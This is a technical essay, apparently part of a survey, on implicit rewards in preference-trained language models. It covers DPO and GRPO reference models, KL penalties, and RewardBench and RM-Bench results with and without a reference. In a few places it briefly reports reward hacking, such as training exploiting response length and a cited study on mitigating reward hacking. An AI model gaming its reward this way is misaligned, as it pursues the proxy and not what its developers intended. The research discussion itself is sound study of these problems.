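Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied moving references to DPO. They worried that long training against a fixed reference lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, shifting probability to responses outside the data. Their hard update copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals. Their soft update sets the reference to a weighted average of the two models' parameters after every step. On a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the best settings were an interval of 512 steps for the hard update and a weight of 0.5 to 0.6 on the current policy for the soft update.

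With a weight of 0.6, the reference is on average less than one step behind the policy, so the finished model's implicit reward against its last reference is close to zero for every response. Training also has no fixed optimum, because DPO sets the policy's target margin relative to the reference's margin. Each time the policy moves towards this target, the reference follows and the target moves further away, so the final margins depend on how long the developer trained.

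Gorbatovski and colleagues report a gain of 9.5 points over ordinary DPO for Llama 3 on general benchmarks. The summarisation study just described found no similar benefit for DPO. With the moving reference, DPO scored 0.4 and 1.4 points lower on two Pythia models, and 1.2 and 1.8 points higher on two Qwen models. The experimenters suggest that resets help reinforcement learning by avoiding narrow peaks in a reward model's scores, and DPO has no separate reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists another variant, sDPO, which splits the preference data into parts and updates the reference as training moves through them. Each round therefore learns from different comparisons, so the β/K rule does not strictly apply.

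### Scoring with the initial model or the previous iteration

In these methods the reference affects how the policy trains, and it can also affect which data the policy trains on. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, for example, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on English data. The model wrote ten responses to each prompt in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. The researchers scored each response by its implicit reward, always computed with the instruction in English, minus a penalty for length. They then paired the best and worst responses to each prompt for another round of DPO.

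The second-round experiments compared two reference models for the scoring, the initial SFT model and the model from the previous iteration. The win rates are averages over the five languages.

| Reference for scoring | Length-corrected win rate | Plain win rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial SFT model | 18.24 | 26.43 | 2254.6 |
| Previous iteration | 16.74 | 26.62 | 2371.2 |

With the previous iteration as the reference, responses were 5 per cent longer and the length-corrected win rate was 1.5 points lower than with the initial model. Yang and colleagues think the model's changing preferences then influence the scores, so training can exploit accidental patterns such as length. Based on the stage identity, the initial model might do better because it keeps the contribution of the original English preference data in the score, whereas a later reference removes it and leaves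 mostly what the model learned from its own labels.

This explanation is tentative because the paper's notation is unclear about which model supplied the numerator. If the latest model supplied both the numerator and the reference, the log ratio would be zero for every response, and only the length penalty would distinguish the responses. The comparison also comes from a single pair of runs.

### What the penalty in GRPO recovers

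Both R1-Zero and NVIDIA's model were trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each sampled response, GRPO's penalty is u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref/π. The average of this penalty over responses drawn from π is exactly KL(π ‖ π_ref). But GRPO differentiates the penalty on responses it has already sampled, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* warns that differentiating a log ratio on fixed samples does not generally give the gradient of the KL divergence.

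For GRPO's term, we can work out what it gives instead. If the samples come from the current policy, the average gradient is Σ (π − π_ref)·∇log π. The part with π vanishes because probabilities sum to one, and the rest is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. Treating each response as a single action, the policy stops changing when

r(x, y) = c(x) − β·π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)

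for some c(x) that depends only on the prompt. The reward still rises with π/π_ref, so the order of responses is the same as under the usual formula. The gaps differ. In the three-response example with the SFT reference and β = 1, the usual formula gives −0.18, 0 and 0.69, while this one gives −0.20, 0 and 0.50 when c(x) is 1. The two nearly agree when the policy has moved little and diverge as it moves further. The β/K rule relies on the usual formula, so for R1-Zero the figure of 0.000038 is an idealisation.

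GRPO also divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for responses to the same prompt. If a checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to others, this division widens the gap between them to 2 when half the answers are correct, and to about 10 when one in a hundred is. A single recorded β therefore acts like a smaller coefficient on very easy and very hard questions, and its effect on a question changes as the model improves.

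### Training without a KL term

According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, because it slows training and may not improve performance. NVIDIA kept a small penalty. It argues that those who recommend removing it are often working with base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas its own training started from a model that could already reason coherently.

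*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that the objective with β = 0 does not involve the base model. The log ratio of the final model to the initial one therefore measures only how far training moved each response's log-probability, which need not be proportional to the training reward.

A single update can show the difference. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and a wrong answer a probability of 0.3. The checker gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, so the average reward is 0.7. A gradient step on the expected reward changes each answer's logit in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The table gives the result for a step size of 1, treating each answer as a single choice with its own logit.

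| | Reward | Before | After | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct answer | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Rare correct answer | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0.30 | 0.23 | −0.27 |

The rare correct answer earned the full reward but becomes slightly less likely, because the common one gains probability faster. Someone who read the log ratio as a reward would conclude that the developer preferred the common answer. With a KL penalty and full convergence, both correct answers would have the same log ratio.

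Some update rules preserve the reward. If each step multiplies every probability by exp(η·r) and renormalises, then after t steps the log ratio between the trained model and the starting model is t·η·r plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The trained model is then the optimum of a KL-penalised objective with β = 1/(t·η), even though the developer never set a penalty. Ordinary gradient training of a neural network generally does not follow this rule, because responses share parameters and common responses have more influence on the update.

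Changing the reference from one checkpoint to another in the same run can reverse which answers the log ratio favours. The gradient regularisation study trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems without a KL penalty. On the hardest group of test questions, accuracy rose from 11.7 per cent for the initial model to 15.2 per cent after 250 steps, then fell to 14.3 per cent after 1,000. For the group as a whole, the final model's log ratio therefore favours correct answers if the reference is the initial model, and wrong answers if it is the step-250 checkpoint. The checker rewarded correct answers throughout, and accuracy on the easiest group was higher at step 1,000 than at step 250.

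### Stopping before the optimum

Even with a KL penalty, the log ratio recovers the reward only at the optimum. Developers approach the optimum through repeated updates, as Zhao notes, and they stop when the results are good enough or the budget runs out.

The log ratio then also depends on the stopping rule. The developers of Zephyr, a model trained with DPO, kept the last checkpoint because overfitting did not seem to hurt performance. Liu and colleagues followed the same recipe from the same SFT model but chose their checkpoint by validation loss. At β = 0.1, the models scored 13.42 and 14.03 on AlpacaEval 2. Although the reference and coefficient were the same, applying the formula to the two models would give different rewards.

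R1-Zero is an example of how far a policy can be from the optimum. With an exact KL penalty at β = 0.001 and a reward gap of 1 between correct and wrong answers, even one converged round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^1000. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 19, or adds 2.9 to the log odds. The comparison is rough because these are test questions and the average hides large differences between them. Multiplying 2.9 by the recorded coefficient of 0.001 gives a reward gap of about 0.003, several hundred times smaller than the gap of 1 assumed for the checker.

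## Tests with the right, the wrong and no reference

Researchers can measure how much the reference matters by keeping a trained model fixed and comparing how accurate its implicit reward is under different references. This requires pairs of responses in which the better one is already known. Two benchmarks from 2024 supply such pairs, and the papers that introduced them also report scores without a reference.

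### RewardBench

In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, which they describe as the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the item right if the chosen response scores higher. Random scores would be right half the time. Only the order of the two scores counts, so the value of β doesn't affect the result.

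| Section | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Answer from a stronger model, or with a higher rating | Answer from a weaker model, or with a lower rating |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answer that follows the instruction | Often a well-written answer to a slightly different question |
| Safety | 740 | Refusal of a harmful request (490 pairs) or answer to a harmless one (250 pairs) | Harmful answer or needless refusal |
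| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics | Code with a bug or a wrong solution |

Lambert and colleagues scored 14 DPO-trained models twice, once with a reference model and once by the policy's probabilities alone. The table shows seven of them. The last four columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the reference is dropped.

| | Average with reference | Average without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
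|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 70.4 | 62.4 | −11.5 | −15.9 | −9.8 | +5.4 |
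| OLMo 7B Instruct | 69.7 | 60.0 | −6.1 | −13.7 | −25.3 | +6.1 |

The average fell for all 14 models, by 4.5 to 18.0 points. This agrees with the controlled runs of Liu, Liu and Cohan, but the changes differed widely between sections. Safety fell by 9.8 to 48.7 points and Chat Hard by 9.7 to 30.7. Changes in Reasoning ranged from −1.6 to +13.7 points, with 11 of the 14 models improving. Chat accuracy fell for 11 models but rose for the three Qwen1.5 models, by 25.1, 30.7 and 35.8 points.

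Dropping the reference also changed which model had the highest average. Mixtral fell from first to fifth, and Qwen1.5 7B Chat rose from eleventh to first.

As before, the share of pairs that change order is at least as large as the change in accuracy. For Nous Hermes, at least 48.7 per cent of the safety pairs must have changed order. Its safety score on the paper's main leaderboard is 82.3, so its accuracy without a reference would be about 34 per cent, well below chance. This figure is approximate because the leaderboard and the comparison don't match exactly. Mixtral's four section scores average 77.8 on the leaderboard but 82.2 in the comparison, which probably used a different version of the benchmark.

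### Possible reasons for the uneven losses

Lambert and colleagues point out that a sum of log-probabilities penalises longer responses, but they leave the study of reference-free scoring to later work. The explanations below are therefore hypotheses, although the benchmark's design constrains them somewhat.

Length can't explain the overall loss. Lambert and colleagues built the benchmark so that chosen responses are about as long as rejected ones or shorter, which should help a score that falls with every token. Length could hurt the score in the 250 safety pairs where the better response is a full answer and the worse one is a refusal. These pairs make up 34 per cent of the section, so they could lower the safety score by at most 34 points. If the comparison used the same mix of pairs, at least 15 of the 48.7 points that Nous Hermes lost must come from pairs in which refusing was right.

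For those pairs, the reference's refusal rate may matter more. The reference-free reward equals the log ratio plus β times the reference's log-probability. If the SFT model rarely refuses, preference training can make refusals much more likely and still leave them less likely than a fluent harmful answer. This is why the refusal in the three-response example ranks first with the SFT model as the reference and last with the uniform reference.

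The same sum may explain why reasoning scores held up. Many of the code pairs differ by only one or two tokens, so the effects of length and style nearly cancel. A model trained on a lot of code is likely to assign the correct version a higher probability even before preference training. The log ratio subtracts this initial difference and keeps only what preference training changed, whereas the reference-free reward includes both. If so, the policy gets most of its ability to tell correct code from buggy code from the reference model, and most of its preference for refusing harmful requests from later training.

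A similar argument applies in reverse to Chat Hard. Its rejected responses are often polished text on a related subject, to which any good language model assigns fairly high probability. Subtracting the reference's log-probability removes much of the credit for polish. Testing these ideas would require the policy and reference margins for each pair, not just the accuracies.

### A wrong reference and an undocumented one

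Lambert and colleagues also tried what they call the "wrong" reference, a similar but different base model. They report that accuracy fell to about chance level. They give this result in one sentence, without a table or the models' names, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison above.

The result is still plausible. By the change-of-reference formula, the error in each reward gap is β times the difference between the two references' margins. This difference is unrelated to the preferences and can easily exceed the change that training made to the policy's margin. Suppose that training moved every margin by 4 towards the better response, as it would at the optimum with β = 0.1 and 60 per cent of raters preferring that response. Suppose also that the two references' log-probabilities differ on each token by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1. For a pair of 200-token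 responses, the difference between the references' margins then has a standard deviation of √400, or 20. If this difference is normally distributed around zero, the reward ranks only 58 per cent of pairs correctly. With a standard deviation of 4, it would rank 84 per cent correctly.

This would also explain why a wrong reference gives results near chance, while no reference can give results far above or below it. Two similar base models both assign low probability to long or unusual responses, so most of that effect cancels and the remaining error is close to random. Without a reference, the effect remains, and the error consistently favours the same kinds of response.

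An analyst may use a wrong reference without knowing it. Lambert and colleagues found that some developers do not make clear whether their reference was a base model or an SFT model. They name Mixtral and the Qwen chat models, whose developers document only that they trained them with DPO. They add that these models still perform well.

Mixtral had the highest average with the reference and lost the most without it, as one would expect if its reference were at least roughly right. The Qwen results are harder to interpret. On the leaderboard, the Qwen models score only 53.6 to 62.3 on Chat, compared with 95.8 to 97.5 for the Tulu 2 models, and their Chat scores rise sharply when the reference is dropped. A mismatched reference could have caused this. However, the Qwen models beat the Tulu 2 models on both Chat Hard and Reasoning with that same reference, so a mismatch would have to lower scores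 mainly on ordinary chat.

### RM-Bench

When a reference model is unavailable, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) sets π_ref(y|x) to 1 for every response, which amounts to using the equal-weight reference.

RM-Bench makes it harder to pick the better response by its style. In RewardBench, the chosen response often comes from a stronger model, and a reward model can succeed by detecting that model's style. For RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses, and the rejected ones contain factual errors, faulty reasoning or needless refusals. The main exception is harmful answers, which came from an uncensored model. Each response has a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. RM-Bench compares every chosen version with every rejected version, which gives nine comparisons for each prompt.

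The experiment on references used 13-billion-parameter Tulu models, each trained with DPO on one of four preference data sets. Their reference was the SFT model, Tulu 2 13B. The experiment compared them with explicit reward models (the separate networks that standard RLHF uses) trained on the same data. The table gives the average accuracy for both kinds of model.

| Preference data | DPO, no reference | DPO, SFT reference | Explicit reward model |
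|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4 | 62.1 | 60.1 |
| StackExchange | 53.6 | 59.9 | 56.9 |
| Nectar | 44.6 | 58.8 | 54.1 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8 | 57.5 | 52.2 |

Including the reference raised accuracy by between 6.3 and 14.2 points. Without it, the four models averaged 50.1 per cent, almost exactly chance. Unlike the RewardBench comparison, this one covers models from a single family with a known reference, so an undocumented starting point cannot explain the difference.

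Length may explain why the reference-free scores are so close to 50. In the chat section, concise responses average 40 tokens and detailed ones between 351 and 489. If the reference-free reward always preferred the response in the shorter style, it would be right in the three comparisons where the chosen response has the shorter style and wrong in the three where it has the longer one. Its overall accuracy would be (100 + N)/3, where N is its accuracy when both responses have the same style. An N of 50 gives an overall accuracy of 50. The Nectar model's 44.6 would require an N of about 34, so something besides length must have lowered that model's score.

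Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO with a reference leads the explicit reward models by 2.0 to 5.3 points because the reference improves the reward by scaling it. But the formula subtracts the reference's log-probability, which can reorder responses in a way that scaling cannot. The drop in accuracy without a reference shows that the subtraction matters to the DPO models, but it doesn't explain why they did better than a network that never had a reference.

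### Choosing a reference by its accuracy

Although the intended reference raised average accuracy in these tests, an analyst without the training records could choose the wrong reference by trying several and keeping the one with the highest accuracy. The implicit reward depends on the difference between the policy's margin and the reference's margin, so a reference that favours the rejected responses can also raise accuracy.

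If a policy assigns equal probability to the two responses in every benchmark pair, its margins are all zero. Its implicit reward then has an accuracy of 100 per cent against a reference whose margins for the chosen responses are all −3, and zero against one whose margins are all +3. The general construction of a reference for any reward implies that the same is possible for real models. For any policy with positive probabilities and any benchmark with consistent labels, some reference gives an accuracy of 100 per cent and another gives zero.

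Choosing the reference by accuracy could also give one model different references for different sections. For Nous Hermes, using the reference raises accuracy by 48.7 points on Safety and lowers it by 13.7 on Reasoning. An analyst would then keep the reference for Safety and drop it for Reasoning, although the model was trained with only one reference.

Low accuracy can correctly reflect what a developer trained for. With a reference, Zephyr 7B Gemma ranked the refusal first in only 25.0 per cent of the pairs about dangerous requests, but ranked the answer first in 92.4 per cent of the pairs about harmless questions that sound alarming. Lambert and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model was trained for helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. If they are right, a reference that raised the refusal score would improve the benchmark result but make it a less accurate reflection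 of the training.

Accuracy measures how well a policy and a reference together reproduce the benchmark's labels, which is what matters for ranking responses by the log ratio. To treat accuracy as evidence about the model's objective, an analyst also needs a reason, independent of accuracy, for choosing that reference.

### Errors that remain with the right reference

The implicit reward can be unreliable on new responses even with the correct reference. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same starting models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) on the same preference data. They knew the reference because they ran the training themselves.

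On held-out pairs from the training source, the two kinds of reward model did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52 per cent of experiments. On pairs from other sources, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90 per cent. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy fell by a mean of 3 per cent across five kinds of distribution shift, and by at most 7 per cent. These drops are smaller than most of the drops on RewardBench when the reference was removed, though the test sets differ.

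The gap also affected further training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B. The model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 10.09 to 13.86 with the explicit reward model's labels and to 11.13 with the implicit reward's.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to how the two rewards depend on words. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's hidden representation of the response, a list of numbers that tends to encode meaning. Training it on one response raises the scores of responses with similar representations, even if they share no words. The implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Making one token more likely leaves less probability for tokens that could replace it, so training on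 a response can lower the reward of a paraphrase.

They prove an extreme version for single-token responses, assuming that training leaves the hidden representations unchanged. Each token has its own set of weights, and DPO only updates the weights of tokens that appear in the training responses. For two tokens that never appeared, the policy's margin stays equal to the reference's, so the reward gap is zero and accuracy stays at 50 per cent however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can still rank such tokens correctly if their representations are well organised. Scoring the same pair without a reference would give the initial model's margin, which may favour the right token but contains no information from the preference data.

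In an experiment with longer responses, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of the time. Accuracy far below chance therefore does not by itself show that the analyst picked the wrong reference, since it can occur even with the one used in training.

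The next experiments used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and two training sets, the general UltraFeedback and the mathematical RewardMATH.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
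| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse when the wording changed, and as well or better when the subject changed. This might explain why DPO models scored better on RM-Bench despite Lin and colleagues' findings. Half of the RM-Bench average comes from mathematics and code, while most of the preference data in that experiment was general conversation. The results on held-out pairs are harder to reconcile, because Lin and colleagues found the two kinds of model about equal, whereas Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback. The size of the error probably depends on the models and training settings.

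Some researchers had suspected a different cause: that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, against 98.0 per cent for the explicit model, although the policy produced no valid routes itself. This is possible because the implicit reward uses a log ratio, and training can multiply the probability of a correct response by 100 and still leave it negligible. Razin and colleagues also examined implicit reward models without a reference distribution, and conclude that the reference term does not explain the gap either.

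*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a more recent benchmark, gives a similar result for style. It pairs each prompt with four responses that differ in features such as formality and technical detail, then rewrites the prompt so that only one of the four suits it. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 8B family chose the better of two responses 62.7 per cent of the time, and the DPO model from the same family did so 55.4 per cent of the time. When choosing the best of all four, where chance is 25 per cent, they scored 39.3 and 31.1 per cent.

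Zhou and Li also tested the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which uses no reference, and it scored 61.3 per cent on pairs. That is higher than the Tulu DPO model's score, but the two scores come from different language models as well as different formulas, so they do not show whether the Tulu model would have done better without its reference.

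## Arguments for treating one reference as the right one

Benchmark accuracy can show which reference ranks responses well, but a claim about what a model aims at needs a separate reason for choosing a reference. There are five options: the reference used in training, the base model, a uniform reference, whichever reference predicts best, and no reference at all. Most researchers choose a reference for practical purposes and make no claim about the model's objective, but some who use the uniform reference say the resulting reward shows what the model prefers. The arguments for the other four options are reconstructions, though several of their premises come from published work.

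### The reference used in training

Rafailov and colleagues define the implicit reward by the trained model and its reference model together, and Razin and colleagues write that the reference is "canonically" the model from which training started. These definitions serve a training method. It takes three premises to turn them into a claim about the model's objective:

- A model's objective is whatever its training optimised.
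- Training optimised a particular reward under a penalty for leaving a particular reference.
- The formula returns that reward, up to a function of the prompt, only with that reference and that coefficient.

The last premise holds if training reached its optimum, because two different references never give equivalent rewards. The first premise is open to doubt, and we can test it with a thought experiment.

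Suppose one developer starts from the SFT model in the three-response example and another starts from the base model. Both use β = 1, and each chooses a reward that leads exactly to the final model's probabilities. The first developer has to give the refusal the highest reward (0.69) and the direct answer the lowest (−0.18). The second has to give the hedged answer the highest reward (1.10) and penalise the refusal (−0.92). Suppose also that the two runs end with identical weights, which is mathematically possible but would be an extraordinary coincidence in practice.

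The two models give the same responses to every prompt, perform the same internal computations and would change in the same way under further training. But if the training reference is the right one, their objectives conflict, because one favours refusals and the other disfavours them. Knowing which model is which doesn't help predict what either will do next.

A defender can reply that a model's objective may depend on its history, as a biological function does on a common view in the philosophy of biology. On this view, the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection kept earlier hearts that pumped. An exact copy of a heart that formed by chance would pump equally well but have no function. Two identical models could likewise have different objectives if they acquired their probabilities for different reasons. The objective would then help explain a model's behaviour but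 not predict it.

This reply is coherent, but the history does not single out a reference as clearly as it seems to. Write π* for the final model and ρ for the reference that a developer used. Each developer's reward is log(π*/ρ), so the full training objective, including the penalty, is

E[ log(π*/ρ) ] − KL( π ‖ ρ ) = E[ log π* − log π ] = −KL( π ‖ π* )

The reference cancels, so both developers maximised the same quantity, closeness to the final model, and differed only in how they divided it into a reward and a penalty. To call the reward alone the objective, we need a reason to treat the penalty as only a safeguard. Rafailov and colleagues offer one, which is that the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar responses. Korbak and colleagues would not accept it, because they see the reference as part of the target. Whether the penalty is a safeguard or part of the objective then depends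 on what the developers intended.

If the objective is a historical fact, the training records are also better evidence for it than the log ratio, which includes any training error. An auditor who has the original reward model or automatic checker can examine it directly. The log ratio is more useful after DPO, which never produces a separate reward model. Even complete records can fail to settle which reference is the right one, as with R1-Zero, which had 26 successive references.

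### The base model

The argument for using the base model as the reference is that pretraining teaches a model to predict text, while any aims come from later training. The log ratio to the base model includes everything that later training changed, so on this view it captures all of the model's aims and none of its knowledge of language.

Rafailov and colleagues describe pretraining in a way that supports this argument, though they do not make it themselves. They point out that people with very different goals, priorities and skills wrote the training text. A model should know about a misconception that half the population believes, for example, without asserting it in half of its answers. They see later training as selecting the desired responses from this wide range of knowledge and abilities.

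The base model also has an advantage over the SFT model as the reference. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) argues that ordinary supervised fine-tuning is a special case of learning an implicit reward, with a different measure of divergence and no KL term. If so, an analyst who uses the SFT model as the reference subtracts the reward that model learned from the demonstrations. Using the base model instead keeps that reward, although there is still no recorded coefficient for weighting it.

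The main difficulty with using the base model as the reference is that this also subtracts whatever the base model already did. Suppose that 99 per cent of both the base model's and the final model's responses to some prompt thank the user. If we sort responses only by whether they do this, both log ratios are zero, so the implicit reward is the same whether or not a response thanks the user, even though the final model almost always does. But a quirk that rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent of responses gets a log ratio of 2.30.

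Further training for courtesy would show up mainly as a penalty on discourteous responses. If the share of courteous responses rose from 99 to 99.9 per cent, their log ratio would be only 0.009, while that of discourteous ones would be −2.30. Even at 100 per cent, the log ratio of courteous responses would be only about 0.01. The gap between the two log ratios still measures what training changed, but it would be the same whether a developer valued the existing courtesy and left it alone or did not care about it.

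Leanings of this kind can also concern values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared models from the Gemma and Llama families on prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". The pretrained Llama 3.2 3B ranked words about agency, such as "success", higher than the pretrained Gemma 2 2B did, while Gemma gave higher ranks to words about communion (relationships with others), such as "love". Reward models built on the two families with identical preference data differed in the same way. An analyst who uses a Llama model's own base as the reference removes this leaning from the reward, even if the finished model's answers still show it.

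A defender can answer that a leaning in predicted text is not an aim. A base model that continues the prompt with "freedom" may only reflect which texts its developer collected. This distinction is fair for the base model, but it is harder to maintain for the finished model, which users treat as an assistant and whose answers contain the same leaning. The defender would have to say that the same habit is an aim if fine-tuning introduced it but not if pretraining did. That again appeals to the model's history, so it runs into the identical-weights problem. It is also unclear where pretraining ends for a family with a midtraining stage, such as Olmo 3.

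### A uniform reference

A uniform reference avoids both difficulties. It does not depend on a model's history, so two identical models always have the same reward. The reward also reflects the model's courtesy, since the log-probabilities of courteous and discourteous responses differ by log(0.99/0.01), or 4.60. The argument for a uniform reference is that behaviour is the evidence for an objective, that all of it should count, and that any other reference discards some of it.

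Li and colleagues take a version of this position when they argue for the endogenous reward. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025), which studies how to transfer preferences to small models, derives a reward from the same inverse reinforcement learning theory and divides it by response length. The paper states that this average log-likelihood "naturally reflects the inherent preferences of the language model".

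But if all behaviour counts, then grammar, word frequency and response length count as goals too. Suppose that at some point in a sentence a model writes "began" with probability 0.02 and its synonym "commenced" with probability 0.0002. The gap in log-probability is 4.61, almost the same as the gap between courtesy and discourtesy, so under this reward the preference for the more common word is about as strong as the preference for thanking the user. Whether the reward favours longer or shorter responses even depends on which of the two uniform references the analyst means.

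Li and colleagues can answer this because their theory assumes that near-optimal demonstrators wrote the training text. If people write "began" because it serves their purposes better, a preference for it is part of what they want. But the assumption conflicts with Rafailov and colleagues' description of the same text as the product of mixed goals and uneven skill.

Measurements also count against reading the log-probability as a measure of quality. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) extracted rewards from fine-tuned models and correlated them with standard scores for the models' responses. They compared ordinary likelihood training with IQLearn, an inverse reinforcement learning method that adds a penalty on large token rewards to the likelihood loss. In this version, IQLearn also learns from some of the model's own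 responses. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Task | Score | Likelihood training | IQLearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising forum posts | ROUGE-1 (word overlap with a human summary) | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| English-German translation | BLEU (overlap with a human translation) | −0.05 | 0.43 |
| School mathematics | Accuracy with a calculator | −0.02 | 0.17 |

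The correlations cover whole validation sets, so they also compare responses to different prompts, and implicit rewards have no common zero point across prompts. This may lower the correlations for likelihood training. Even so, a reward that represented the demonstrators' goals should correlate better than this with measures of how well they achieved them.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, found a related problem when they used the log-probability to train models for creative and professional writing. The models' output became more predictable and less varied, which the researchers call triviality bias. They trace it to one part of the reward by splitting the log-probability of the fine-tuned model, π_s, into the log-probability under the model before fine-tuning, π_b, and a log ratio:

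log π_s = log π_b + log( π_s/π_b )

The term log π_b rewards whatever is common in general text. Their corrected reward adds an extra helping of the log ratio, k·(1 − π_s)^λ·log(π_s/π_b), to the log-probability of each token. The factor in brackets makes this addition small for tokens that the model was almost certain to write anyway. If we replace the changing weight with a constant c, the corrected reward is

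(1 + c)·log π_s − c·log π_b

This is an implicit reward whose reference is proportional to π_b raised to the power c/(1 + c). The reference is uniform when c is zero and approaches π_b as c grows, so the correction moves the reference part of the way from uniform to the earlier model.

A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1 on the literature and arts section of a writing benchmark. Training on the plain log-probability raised the score to 64.6, and training on the corrected reward raised it to 67.8. On a test of creative continuation, the plain log-probability lowered the score from 85.8 to 84.7, while the corrected reward raised it to 86.4. A related model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.1 to 48.9 with the plain log-probability and to 50.2 with the corrected reward. The log-probability is therefore a useful training signal, especially in mathematics,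 even though parts of it have little to do with quality.

A defender of the uniform reference could use it for a narrower purpose, as a baseline for testing proposed goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts from a specified goal, such as an agent getting some cheese, and measures how well the hypothesis that the agent pursues this goal predicts its actions. The measure subtracts the predictive accuracy of uniform guessing, so a score of zero means the hypothesis predicts no better than chance. Because the analyst proposes the goal instead of inferring it from the probabilities, word frequency becomes a goal only if someone proposes it. However, an agent that reliably avoids the cheese also scores as goal-directed unless the analyst adds a sign for doing better or worse than a random policy. The goal "write grammatical text" would also presumably predict every language model's output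 far better than chance, so the baseline alone does not separate habits of language from the aims that interest an auditor.

### The reference that predicts best

One could also choose the reference empirically, without settling what a reference represents. On this approach, each reference yields a hypothesis about the model's reward, and the right reference is the one whose hypothesis best predicts data that nobody used to construct it. Razin and colleagues measure reward models by their accuracy on unseen preferences, and Liu and colleagues compare references for DPO by the quality of the resulting models. Neither group says that the best performer reveals a model's objective, so that step is a reconstruction.

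Held-out data can't identify the right reference if they are more of the model's own responses, because every reference, combined with its own implicit reward, gives the same policy and so predicts those responses equally well. Held-out preferences from another source, such as human raters or a benchmark, can distinguish the references. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* notes that text generation has no external reward comparable to winning a game, so developers have to construct one from data. Whoever picks the raters or the benchmark therefore influences which reference is chosen. Any reward is also the implicit reward for some reference, so an unrestricted search over references can match any consistent set of labels.

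An experiment with a known reward shows how a recovered reward can predict well without matching the training objective. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a reward from a toxicity classifier. They then tried to recover that reward from the trained models' behaviour by fitting a scoring layer to rank non-toxic outputs from after training above toxic outputs from before it. This method does not use log ratios, but the same question arises of how to judge a recovered reward.

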